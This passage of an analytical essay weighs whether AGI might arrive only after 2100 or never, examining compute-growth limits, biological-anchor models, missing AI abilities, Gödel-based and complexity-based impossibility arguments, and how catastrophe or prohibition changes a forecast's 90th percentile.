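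A factor of eight is a lot to overcome, but far less than the startup founder has to overcome. Karnofsky's broader point, that a few decades of failure are weak evidence about the next few, still holds in 2026. The 74 years from now to the end of 2100 are longer than the field has existed, and they will probably contain much more research.

This approach can't give a reliable probability that AGI will arrive after 2100, because the same 70 years without success lead to anything from 1% to 94%, depending on the unit and the starting chance. Even with a small weight, though, it can affect a forecaster's 90th percentile. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive this century if evidence from current systems is a good guide, but sees a 13% chance that it isn't. In that case, the forecaster falls back on Davidson's 1 in 300, which gives an 83% chance of arrival after 2100. The overall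 chance of arrival after 2100 is then 13% × 83%, or just under 11%, so the forecaster's 90% date is "above 2100".

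## Technical obstacles and limits to the growth of computing

A forecaster who trusts the evidence from current AI systems can still put a lot of probability after 2100. AI has improved quickly largely because companies keep multiplying the computing power they use, and they can't keep doing so for much longer. If AGI doesn't arrive before this growth slows, the wait could be very long.

### Soon or much later

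80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, in its October 2026 version, makes this argument in detail. It has three premises:

- Recent progress depends on very fast growth in computing power and in the number of researchers.
- That growth will probably slow between 2028 and 2032.
- If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the yearly chance of it arriving drops substantially.

Suppose the yearly chance of AGI arriving is 6% from 2027 to 2032 and 1% after that. The chance of getting through the first six years without AGI is 0.94⁶, or 69%. The chance of getting through the next 68 years, to the end of 2100, is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50%. The product, 35%, is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. If the yearly chance stayed at 6% throughout, that figure would be only 1%.

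The slowdown moves the median from 2038 to 2064 and the 90% date from 2064 to 2225. For the 90% date to fall after 2100, the yearly chance of AGI after 2032 has to average less than about 2.8% for the rest of the century. A temporary slowdown isn't enough. If the yearly chance were 1% until 2050 and then returned to 6%, less than 3% of the probability would fall after 2100.

80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40% chance of transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for later arrival but before 2036, and 30% for everything else, assuming no major pause. It warns that these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day. The estimates imply an average yearly chance of about 12% up to the end of 2035. The cumulative probability would reach 90% after 2100 only if the yearly chance fell below 1.7% after 2035, about a seventh of its earlier level.

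### What has driven recent progress

The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown more than fourfold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Better algorithms have also cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives a twelvefold yearly increase in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

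Since 2024, much of the improvement in AI models has come from reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems that have checkable answers, and the company adjusts it to make the behavior that led to correct answers more likely. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so companies could scale it up very quickly without much larger budgets. It now uses most of training compute, so it can only grow about as fast as the total.

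Toby Ord expected this gain to run out. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he estimated that the computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched that used in the earlier stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He predicted a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also thought scores on METR's tests might keep rising because companies were paying to run models for longer on each task, which gets expensive.

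The returns to more computing power are also poor by some measures. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving an AI model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that increase takes less than six years. If computing power and algorithms each improved by only 50% a year, it would take about 17 years. It isn't clear how much halving the error matters, though, because a small drop in error can come with a large gain in ability.

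Progress on the main measurements had not slowed by September 2026. The length of task that AI can complete on METR's tests has doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. Revenue from leading AI models grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold yearly rate in the first nine months of 2026. This doesn't contradict Ord's prediction, which was mostly about 2027 and later.

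### Limits on chips, power and researchers

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips. The supply of these chips has grown much faster than TSMC's total production because TSMC has shifted capacity to them that it used mostly for phone chips. AI chips already use about half of the company's most advanced capacity, so shifting capacity can provide only one more doubling of supply. After that, TSMC has to build new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

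80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% growth a year in chip production from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

Electricity is less of a problem. AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%, and power plants are slow to build. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the usual price.

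Money might not run short for a while either. A hundredfold increase in computing power beyond what companies are planning for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars. Revenue from leading AI models is now about $100 billion a year, and at 2026's rate of growth it would reach $10 trillion in less than three years. Growth would have to slow soon after that, because $10 trillion is almost 10% of the world economy.

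The supply of researchers is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000, and its competitors are hiring from the same pool.

AI could get around this last limit by doing the research itself, which is the main reason to doubt that progress will slow. OpenAI says its best internal model can do the work of a human intern. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their coding fourfold, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier. The AI Futures Project estimates that coders at AI companies are only about twice as productive as they would be without AI. Employees' estimates of their own productivity aren't very reliable, and OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit from impressive claims.

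Faster coding also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers' other work takes as long as before. If coding is half of a researcher's job and becomes ten times as fast, the researcher's output rises by only about 80%. In Wiblin's July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that the other half includes the difficult parts, such as choosing experiments and inventing new designs. He still considers an explosion of AI-driven progress credible, though unlikely.

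### How far the yearly chance would fall

The slowdown in computing is well supported, but it doesn't by itself justify a drop from 6% a year to 1%. 80,000 Hours estimates that two years' progress would take three to five years if computing grew more slowly, and five to seven years if the number of researchers also grew much more slowly.

If the yearly chance of AGI falls in proportion to the slowdown in progress, these estimates can replace the invented 1%. The table keeps the 6% chance up to 2032 and changes only the chances after that.

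| After 2032 | Yearly chance | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6% | 1% |
| Slower growth in computing | 2.4% to 4% | 4% to 13% |
| Slower growth in computing and researchers | 1.7% to 2.4% | 13% to 21% |
| The original example | 1% | 35% |

For the original example to hold, two years' progress would have to take twelve years. Slower growth in both computing and the number of researchers is still enough to put the 90% date after 2100, but slower growth in computing alone might not be.

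*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues for a milder slowdown. Even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, better algorithms (threefold a year) and better hardware (1.4-fold a year) would still increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. A tenfold increase now takes about 11 months, so progress would be about 1.7 times slower, which would leave a 6% probability that AGI arrives after 2100. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same speed, but researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so slower growth in computing power would probably slow that improvement too.

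The yearly chance can also fall without any slowdown, because each year without AGI is evidence that it is hard to build. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that current methods are enough, in which case AGI has a 12% chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance that it needs new ideas, in which case the yearly chance is 1%. The overall chance for 2027 is 6.5%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, the forecaster should put the chance that it needs new ideas at about two thirds, and the yearly chance drops to 4.6%. If it still hasn't arrived by 2047, the yearly chance is about 2%. The initial forecast puts 24% of the probability after 2100.

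In his interview with Wiblin, Ord similarly thinks that if more computing power hasn't produced extremely capable AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough. The possible need for a breakthrough is a better reason for a very late 90% date than the chip shortage, since a shortage only delays methods that would eventually work.

### Erdil's case for decades

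Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, is one of the best-known defenders of long timelines. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten years.

Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year, roughly what people worldwide are paid for such work. He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI. If that revenue grew exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But it had grown linearly since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

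His precedent was the internet, where company revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. AI revenue hasn't slowed like that so far, judging by the growth of the leading AI companies, though their growth may differ from Nvidia's.

Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own development without much more computing power. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, progress in algorithms would be ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong", because nobody knows how much extra researchers help when they can't run more experiments.

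Erdil's other argument compares computers with brains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks that require planning and acting. He therefore expected that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced. By his estimate of a brain's computing power, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had as much computing power as about four million people. He expected AI to become more important to the economy than human work when its computing power reached about ten times that of all human brains, around 2045.

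The slowdown that 80,000 Hours describes gives almost the same date for Erdil's threshold. If computing power triples each year until the end of 2028 and then grows by 50% a year, it matches all human brains in about 2036 and passes the threshold in about 2043. The two sources expect similar growth, but they disagree about how much computing power AGI requires and whether AI can do without it.

None of this puts AGI beyond 2100. Erdil's probabilities imply a yearly chance of a little over 3%, and if that chance stayed constant, the probability of AGI would reach 90% in about 2093. In 2023, *AI Timelines* put his median for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs 40 years away, in about 2063. In less than two years, he moved it roughly 18 years earlier.

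### Biological anchors and their long tail

Some older forecasts put probability after 2100 because AGI might need more computing power than anyone can afford this century. One example is Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which estimates when a company could afford to train transformative AI.

Cotra had no direct way to measure the requirement, so she combined several guesses based on biology. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes them. Some start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in whether the AI must learn tasks that take seconds, weeks or years, since longer tasks need more computation to learn. The highest guess is the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history.

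Guesses about how much compute AGI requires span many powers of ten, which gives the forecasts a long tail. As a simplified example, suppose the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 20 powers of ten, starting from what companies can afford today. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 5 percentage points to the chance that it is enough. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for six years and tenfold a decade after that, it will have grown by almost 13 powers of ten by the end of 2100. That leaves a 36% chance that the requirement is still out of reach, about the same as in the example with yearly chances of 6% and 1%.

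Cotra thought her model understated the chance of transformative AI late in the century, because by then researchers might well have found a completely different way to build it.

The Forecasting Research Institute later ran her model with some inputs taken from superforecasters in its 2022 tournament, keeping her estimate of the requirement. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the chance that the necessary computing power is affordable by each date:

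| Computing power affordable by | Cotra's inputs | Some superforecaster inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The new inputs raised the probability that the model left after 2100 from 22% to 39%. The superforecasters did not make this forecast themselves. When the institute later asked them directly about AGI, using a demanding definition, their median probability was 13% by 2070, compared with about 35% from the model.

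Some forecasters argued that spending on AI couldn't keep growing as it had. One team noted that the trend from 2018 would bring spending to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of even the biggest companies. They were right that the trend wouldn't continue. The final training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably cost about $40 million, according to 80,000 Hours. But algorithms improved so much that a slower rise in spending was enough for rapid progress.

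Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten. Over six years, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2,200 and 1.5 million, respectively. Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She had based her estimate mainly on a study of image classification and had said that algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least.

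The model was otherwise the same but gave later dates with the superforecasters' inputs, so those inputs must have implied even slower growth than Cotra's. They have therefore proved less accurate than hers, and the 61% shouldn't be used as a current estimate. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also includes AI speeding up AI research, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

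Correcting the growth rate doesn't remove the long tail. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the most plausible guess about the computing power AGI needs, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. That holds for the middle of the forecast, where the high and low guesses cancel out, but the probability after 2100 comes from the highest guesses, which nothing offsets. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the computing power AGI needs is the hard part, and better growth figures don't help with it.

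Earlier forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a mixed record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI researcher Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999 and predicted 2029, which now looks much more reasonable than it did then.

### Abilities that AI still lacks

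More computing power might not help if current methods can't produce some necessary ability. A commenter on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* suggested that people who see data as the obstacle could still use her model by raising its estimate of the computing power required. That adjustment doesn't work if the ability depends on a new idea rather than more computing power.

According to 80,000 Hours, the strongest version of this objection is that AI may become superhuman at mathematics and coding, where a computer can quickly check the answers, but remain poor at long, vague tasks that depend on a lot of context. Most office jobs consist largely of such tasks. Ord gives the example of running a café. An AI can attempt a mathematics problem 100,000 times and learn from its successes, but nobody will let it run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn how to run a profitable one.

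A related objection is that AI systems don't keep learning after training. A human employee improves at a job over months, but an AI model's internal settings stay fixed after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI can't do most jobs without continual learning, and that it needs far more examples than people do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists his essay alongside an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks large language models are a dead end. Erdil's doubts in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* are about common sense, acting independently and routine physical tasks. He thinks these are harder than mathematics because the abilities they require evolved over such a long time.

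Physical skill matters more for some milestones than for others. A machine that can't fold laundry could still be AGI if the definition covers only cognitive work, but it couldn't fully automate labour.

Claims about what AI can't do have often gone out of date quickly. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this fairly consistently, and GPT-4 did so easily. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, which generative AI doesn't require.

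AI overcame more limits in 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems designed to stay beyond AI's reach, lasted just over a year before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it in September. The 80,000 Hours author had forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Claude Fable 5 also finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours, around human level, using only images of the screen. An earlier model, Claude 3.7, had played Pokémon very badly.

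The mathematics results are weak evidence against the strongest objection, because people who raise it already accept that AI will master problems with checkable answers. Evidence about messier work is more relevant. METR has found that AI is worse at the messier tasks in its tests but is improving at a similar rate on those and the less messy ones. Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund, complained in January 2026 that AI's work was garbage after the first few sentences. In May he said AI agents were doing in hours or days what had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months. That is only one employer's account, and the longest tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests are still only about three hours long.

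Forecasters can't tell from past successes how many obstacles are left. Ord points out in his interview with Wiblin that people keep treating the current benchmark as the last one. There may be one or ten more layers of ability to master.

The people who make these objections mostly expect a delay of years or a few decades:

| Person | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AGI | "several years" (said in 2025) |
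| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | median 2032 |
| Ord | transformative AI | median 2038 |
| Erdil | full automation of remote work | median about 2045 |

Missing abilities can explain a later median without explaining a 90% date after 2100. 80,000 Hours thinks most of the obstacles could delay AGI into the late 2030s. Ord suggests even a superintelligent AI might need practical experience before it could do senior jobs, but he estimates that delay at six months to 20 years.

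A delay of a century would require several missing breakthroughs, or breakthroughs that come very slowly. 80,000 Hours estimates that fundamental advances, such as deep learning, have come about once every ten years. If they continue at that average rate and each one supplies a missing piece, the chance of getting no breakthrough by the end of 2100 is less than 0.1%. Even if AGI needs four, the chance of not getting all four by then is only 6%. If it needs five, the date by which AGI is 90% likely to have arrived falls after 2100.

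If useful breakthroughs instead come every 30 years on average, there is an 8% chance of none by the end of 2100 and a 29% chance of fewer than two. A slower rate is plausible because many advances won't supply the missing ability, and an idea can take decades to become useful. Deep learning relied on insights from the 1970s and 1980s that needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs two such ideas can reasonably answer "above 2100" without believing that AGI is impossible.

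## Arguments that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence

Some people think AGI is impossible, and a few have published arguments for that view. If one of these arguments is right, more time won't help, so a forecaster who takes it seriously has to put some probability on "never". Three of the best-known arguments come from mathematics, but they would rule out different things.

### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

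The oldest of the three arguments uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. Gödel showed how to write a formula, for any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in this system". If the system proved the formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, which means the formula is true.

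The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds in four steps:

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can produce as true are those that some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel formula that it can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this formula is true.
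4. No machine can therefore do everything that a human mind can do.

Adding the missing formula to the machine doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with its own Gödel formula. Programming the machine to keep adding such formulas doesn't help either, because that procedure is itself a rule, and the machine that follows it still has a Gödel formula.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's theorem shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and Chalmers (1995) explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To know more than the machine, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is a simulation of an entire human brain, there is no reason to think anyone could tell that it is consistent by studying it. People could therefore be machines of this kind, with their own Gödel formulas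 that they can't see are true.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, which Gödel's theorem doesn't cover. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also thought people have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that they could assume this and be wrong. Mathematicians have been wrong together before, as with Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which nobody refuted until 1890.

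In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose tried to strengthen the argument. He supposes that a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can establish. She trusts her own reasoning, so on this assumption she concludes that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. F plus the statement "I am F" must then also be sound. She can therefore see that the Gödel formula of this larger system is true, even though the system can't prove it. But if she is F, the larger system should contain everything she has just worked out. Penrose concludes that she can't be F, or any other formal system.

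Chalmers attributes the contradiction to a different assumption, that the mathematician is certain she is sound. He considers a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". Someone certain of her own soundness can work out that believing it would be an error, so she concludes that she doesn't believe it. That makes the sentence true, so she believes it after all and has contradicted herself. This contradiction arises whether or not she is a computer.

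Penrose (1996) replied that Chalmers's contradiction doesn't arise if her certainty covers only statements that a particular computation never stops, because Chalmers's sentence isn't of that type. This seems to be right, but Penrose still has to assume that all humanly accessible methods of proof, taken together, never go wrong about such computations, which nobody has shown.

Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, likewise holds that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that minds aren't machines.

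Even if Lucas were right, his argument would hardly affect AGI forecasts. He accepts that machines could one day reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour and outdo people in nearly every respect, and he admits that the question they would fail on is rather trivial. A machine that failed only on its own Gödel formula could still do nearly all cognitive work.

Penrose thinks mathematical understanding depends on a physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate. Even if he is right, GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath suggest that a great deal of mathematics doesn't need that understanding. Under his view, someone could also build a new kind of machine that uses the same physical process.

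### A mind too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, makes the argument, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates it and answers objections.

They start from the premise that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that evolves, depends on context, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour of such a system, because mathematics can model it only partially and approximately.

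The technical part of the argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, but a single player's money shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run. If many players start with $100 and play 100 rounds, they have about $13,000 on average, while the median player has about 50 cents.

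Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour is non-ergodic in a much messier way than this bet, and that machine learning therefore fails on it. Training adjusts a program until it makes few errors on past examples. The program is mathematically guaranteed to do well on new cases too only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. In their view, this is never true of human life, because people keep creating new situations.

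One objection is that the brain is a physical system, and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the second claim is a conjecture. They add that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. They don't dispute that a computer could run such a model if someone had it. This is a reasonable answer, since showing that a program exists in principle doesn't show that anyone can write it.

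A better objection is that AGI doesn't have to model the brain. A pocket calculator beats people at arithmetic without simulating a brain, and AGI only has to match people's results at other kinds of work. Landgrebe and Smith's own description of intelligence supports this objection. They believe the brain responds well to non-ergodic situations without preparation, even though nobody has an adequate mathematical model of those situations. If the brain can respond well without such a model, the lack of one doesn't prove that a machine can't. They would also need to argue that no program can do whatever the brain does instead.

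Similarly, a trained system may work in new situations even if nothing guarantees that it will. Landgrebe and Smith write that they "remain confident" that learning systems cannot stay reliable as conditions keep changing, but this is well short of a proof.

Skeptics also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found signs that some of the solutions were in AI models' training data. When SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that isn't public, came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it. Similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though part of the gap is due to SWE-bench Pro's harder problems.

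Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests are not evidence that AGI is impossible. But they predict that AI will fail on tests whose material is constantly renewed and absent from its training data. This prediction already looks doubtful, because they acknowledge that models keep making measurable, though more modest, progress on tests designed to keep their material out of training data.

### A proof about learning from data

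The third argument applies more narrowly, to building human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues do not object to treating thought as computation, but in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) they claim to have proved that learning human-like thought from data is intractable. This means that the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer to complete it.

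In their proof, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia can collect examples of situations and what a person did in each. She has to find a program, within a given length limit, that chooses human-like behaviour in new situations slightly more often than chance. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, random guessing is right 5% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but not too fast. If even this is intractable, building real AGI from such data should be too.

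The proof then connects Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The problem consists of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must work out which is true. A learning method that could always do Ingenia's task would also solve this problem, because one could run it on the labelled inputs and check whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. If the problem has no efficient solution, no such learning method can exist.

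Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their formal proof lets the examples come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on the artificial labels of the other problem, in which case the link between the two problems does not hold. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn *every* pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists already knew.

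Human behaviour isn't an arbitrary pattern. Someone playing chess, for example, follows the rules, which excludes a huge number of patterns in advance. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection. Every step still works, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to label those photographs, but neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. The example is also a problem for Landgrebe and Smith because they think all of nature is non-ergodic, and many of the photographs show natural scenes.

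To repair the proof, someone would first have to give a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which van Rooij and colleagues don't do, and then show that behaviour fitting this definition is hard to learn. They might start from people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms, such as encryption, whose results are hard to predict from examples. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the examples include their intermediate steps.

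The repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods suited to what they are learning. Some neural networks have a structure that makes images particularly easy to learn, and a similar structure might exist for human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that one exists, and he has no proof that human behaviour is learnable.

Even if the argument were successfully repaired, it wouldn't show that AGI is impossible. It would show how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, but not how much work is needed at the size that matters for AGI. It also wouldn't cover AI that learns by trial and error instead of by copying people.

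### What the brain's existence shows

In *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, an appendix to his report on AI timelines, Davidson answers claims that AGI is impossible by calling the human brain an "existence proof" of a generally intelligent system. The brain shows that a physical object can be generally intelligent, so AGI, unlike a perpetual-motion machine, would not break the laws of physics.

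Penrose thinks the brain is physical but does something that computers can't. Landgrebe and Smith call their position a strict form of materialism and doubt only that anyone can obtain the right models. The dispute with van Rooij and colleagues is about how hard it is to find the right program from data. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, so its success doesn't show that a much quicker search would work.

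Davidson admits in a footnote that general intelligence might be impossible for anything non-biological. Arguing from the brain's existence that people can build AGI also requires assuming that a machine can do whatever makes the brain intelligent, or something else that works as well, and that people can find out how to build such a machine. The brain's existence makes both assumptions more plausible but doesn't prove either.

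### How an impossibility argument changes a forecast

A forecaster who doubts these arguments may still give them some chance of being right. Suppose she otherwise gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving each year from the start of 2027, which puts her 90th percentile in 2083. If she gives Landgrebe and Smith's argument a 5% chance of being sound, her cumulative probability cannot exceed 95%, and her 90th percentile moves to 2099.

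Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument directly rules out AGI on every kind of machine, so it would be a mistake to do the same for all three arguments and add up the results. If each had an independent 5% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 14%. That is above the 10% at which a forecast no longer has a 90th percentile, but it is not the chance that AGI will never arrive.

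For the other arguments, the forecaster also has to estimate how likely it is that AGI would never arrive *if the argument were sound*. She might give Penrose a 5% chance of being right, and AGI a 20% chance of never arriving if he is. His argument then adds only 1 percentage point to her probability that AGI will never arrive.

People also use "impossible" for claims that affect a forecast in very different ways. The table shows how the same forecaster's forecast changes if she gives a 15% chance to one claim at a time. If present methods can't produce AGI, she lowers the yearly chance to 2%, since researchers will need new ideas. If AGI is impossible this century, she assumes the 4% yearly chance begins in 2101.

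| Claim given a 15% chance | AGI by the end of 2100 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2083 |
| Impossible by present methods | 92% | 2092 |
| Impossible this century | 81% | 2116 |
| Impossible for digital computers, with no other machine ever succeeding | 81% | none |

Doubts about present methods only make the forecast date later, so even a forecaster who is certain that today's methods will fail can give a 90th percentile, the year by which they think AGI is 90% likely to have arrived. A forecaster who believes AGI is impossible this century puts all their probability after 2100, but doesn't have to assign any of it to AGI never arriving.

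If AGI is impossible for digital computers, it will never arrive only if no other kind of machine succeeds, which is the extra condition in the table. Otherwise, it might only be delayed. Tim Dettmers's forecast, for example, left open the possibility that quantum computers could succeed.

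## Catastrophe, prohibition and what a forecast assumes about them

AGI might not exist in 2100 even if it is possible and fairly easy to build. A catastrophe might end AI research, governments might ban it, or the people able to build AGI might decide not to. Some forecasts include these possibilities and others leave them out, which can determine whether the 90% date falls before or after 2100.

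### What forecasters assume

Here, a conditional forecast gives the chance of AGI by some date if nothing interferes, while an unconditional forecast gives the chance that AGI will actually exist by then.

Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume no major disruption to science. It isn't clear whether a ban on AI would count as such a disruption, because the rest of science could carry on as before. They also quote a 2011 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, which asked people to assume only that no global catastrophe halted progress. Under that wording, someone who expected a peaceful and permanent ban should have included it in their forecast.

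Lifland and Jurkovic also made their chart of superhuman-coder forecasts conditional on no catastrophe, slowdown or serious supply disruption. Yet they write that the all-things-considered forecast on the same chart takes geopolitics into account. These statements are hard to reconcile because a government slowdown is one of the main ways geopolitics could change the date.

In 2022, Samotsvety's forecasters gave transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, and AGI a 73% chance with no such condition. If the two milestones were the same, the gap would imply about a 10% chance of a catastrophe coming first, but this figure is very rough because the definitions differed.

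In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't been clear about this either. Its documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to assume in all future forecasts that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. They thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

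That choice seems sensible, since people who know a lot about AI progress may know little about treaties, and readers can add their own estimate of the politics. It also means that any probability the new forecasts put after 2100 has to come from technical difficulty or doubts about the model. The older forecasts may have included the chance of a ban, and nobody can tell how much of their probability after 2100 came from it.

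### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2100 if nothing interferes. She also sees a 10% chance that something will stop AI research before AGI arrives and keep it stopped into the next century. Her unconditional chance of AGI by 2100 is then

0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

The probability of "after 2100 or never" rises from 10% to 19%. Ten of those 19 points are the chance of interference, and the other nine are the chance that there is no interference but AGI is still too hard to build by 2100.

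If a forecaster sees a more than 10% chance that catastrophe or prohibition will prevent AGI through 2100, their 90% date must be after 2100, even if they are sure that AGI would otherwise arrive in 2028.

A catastrophe or ban has less time to prevent AGI if AGI is close. Suppose AGI has a 4% chance of arriving each year and, in each year that it doesn't, there is a 0.5% chance that something permanently stops AI research. The chance that AGI ever arrives is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.96 × 0.005), or 89%, so there is no date by which AGI is 90% likely to have arrived. If AGI instead has a 10% chance of arriving each year and the other risk stays the same, the chance that it ever arrives rises to 96%. Forecasters with early medians should therefore usually put less probability on a ban or a war stopping AI research before AGI arrives.

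### How long a halt has to last

A halt that ends before 2100 may only delay AGI. The forecaster from the previous section gave AGI a 4% chance each year from the start of 2027, which put her 90% date in 2083. If all AI research stopped at the start of 2027 and later resumed where it had left off, every date in her forecast would move later by the length of the halt. An 18-year halt would be enough to move her 90% date past 2100.

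If she isn't sure the halt will happen, it has to last much longer to have the same effect:

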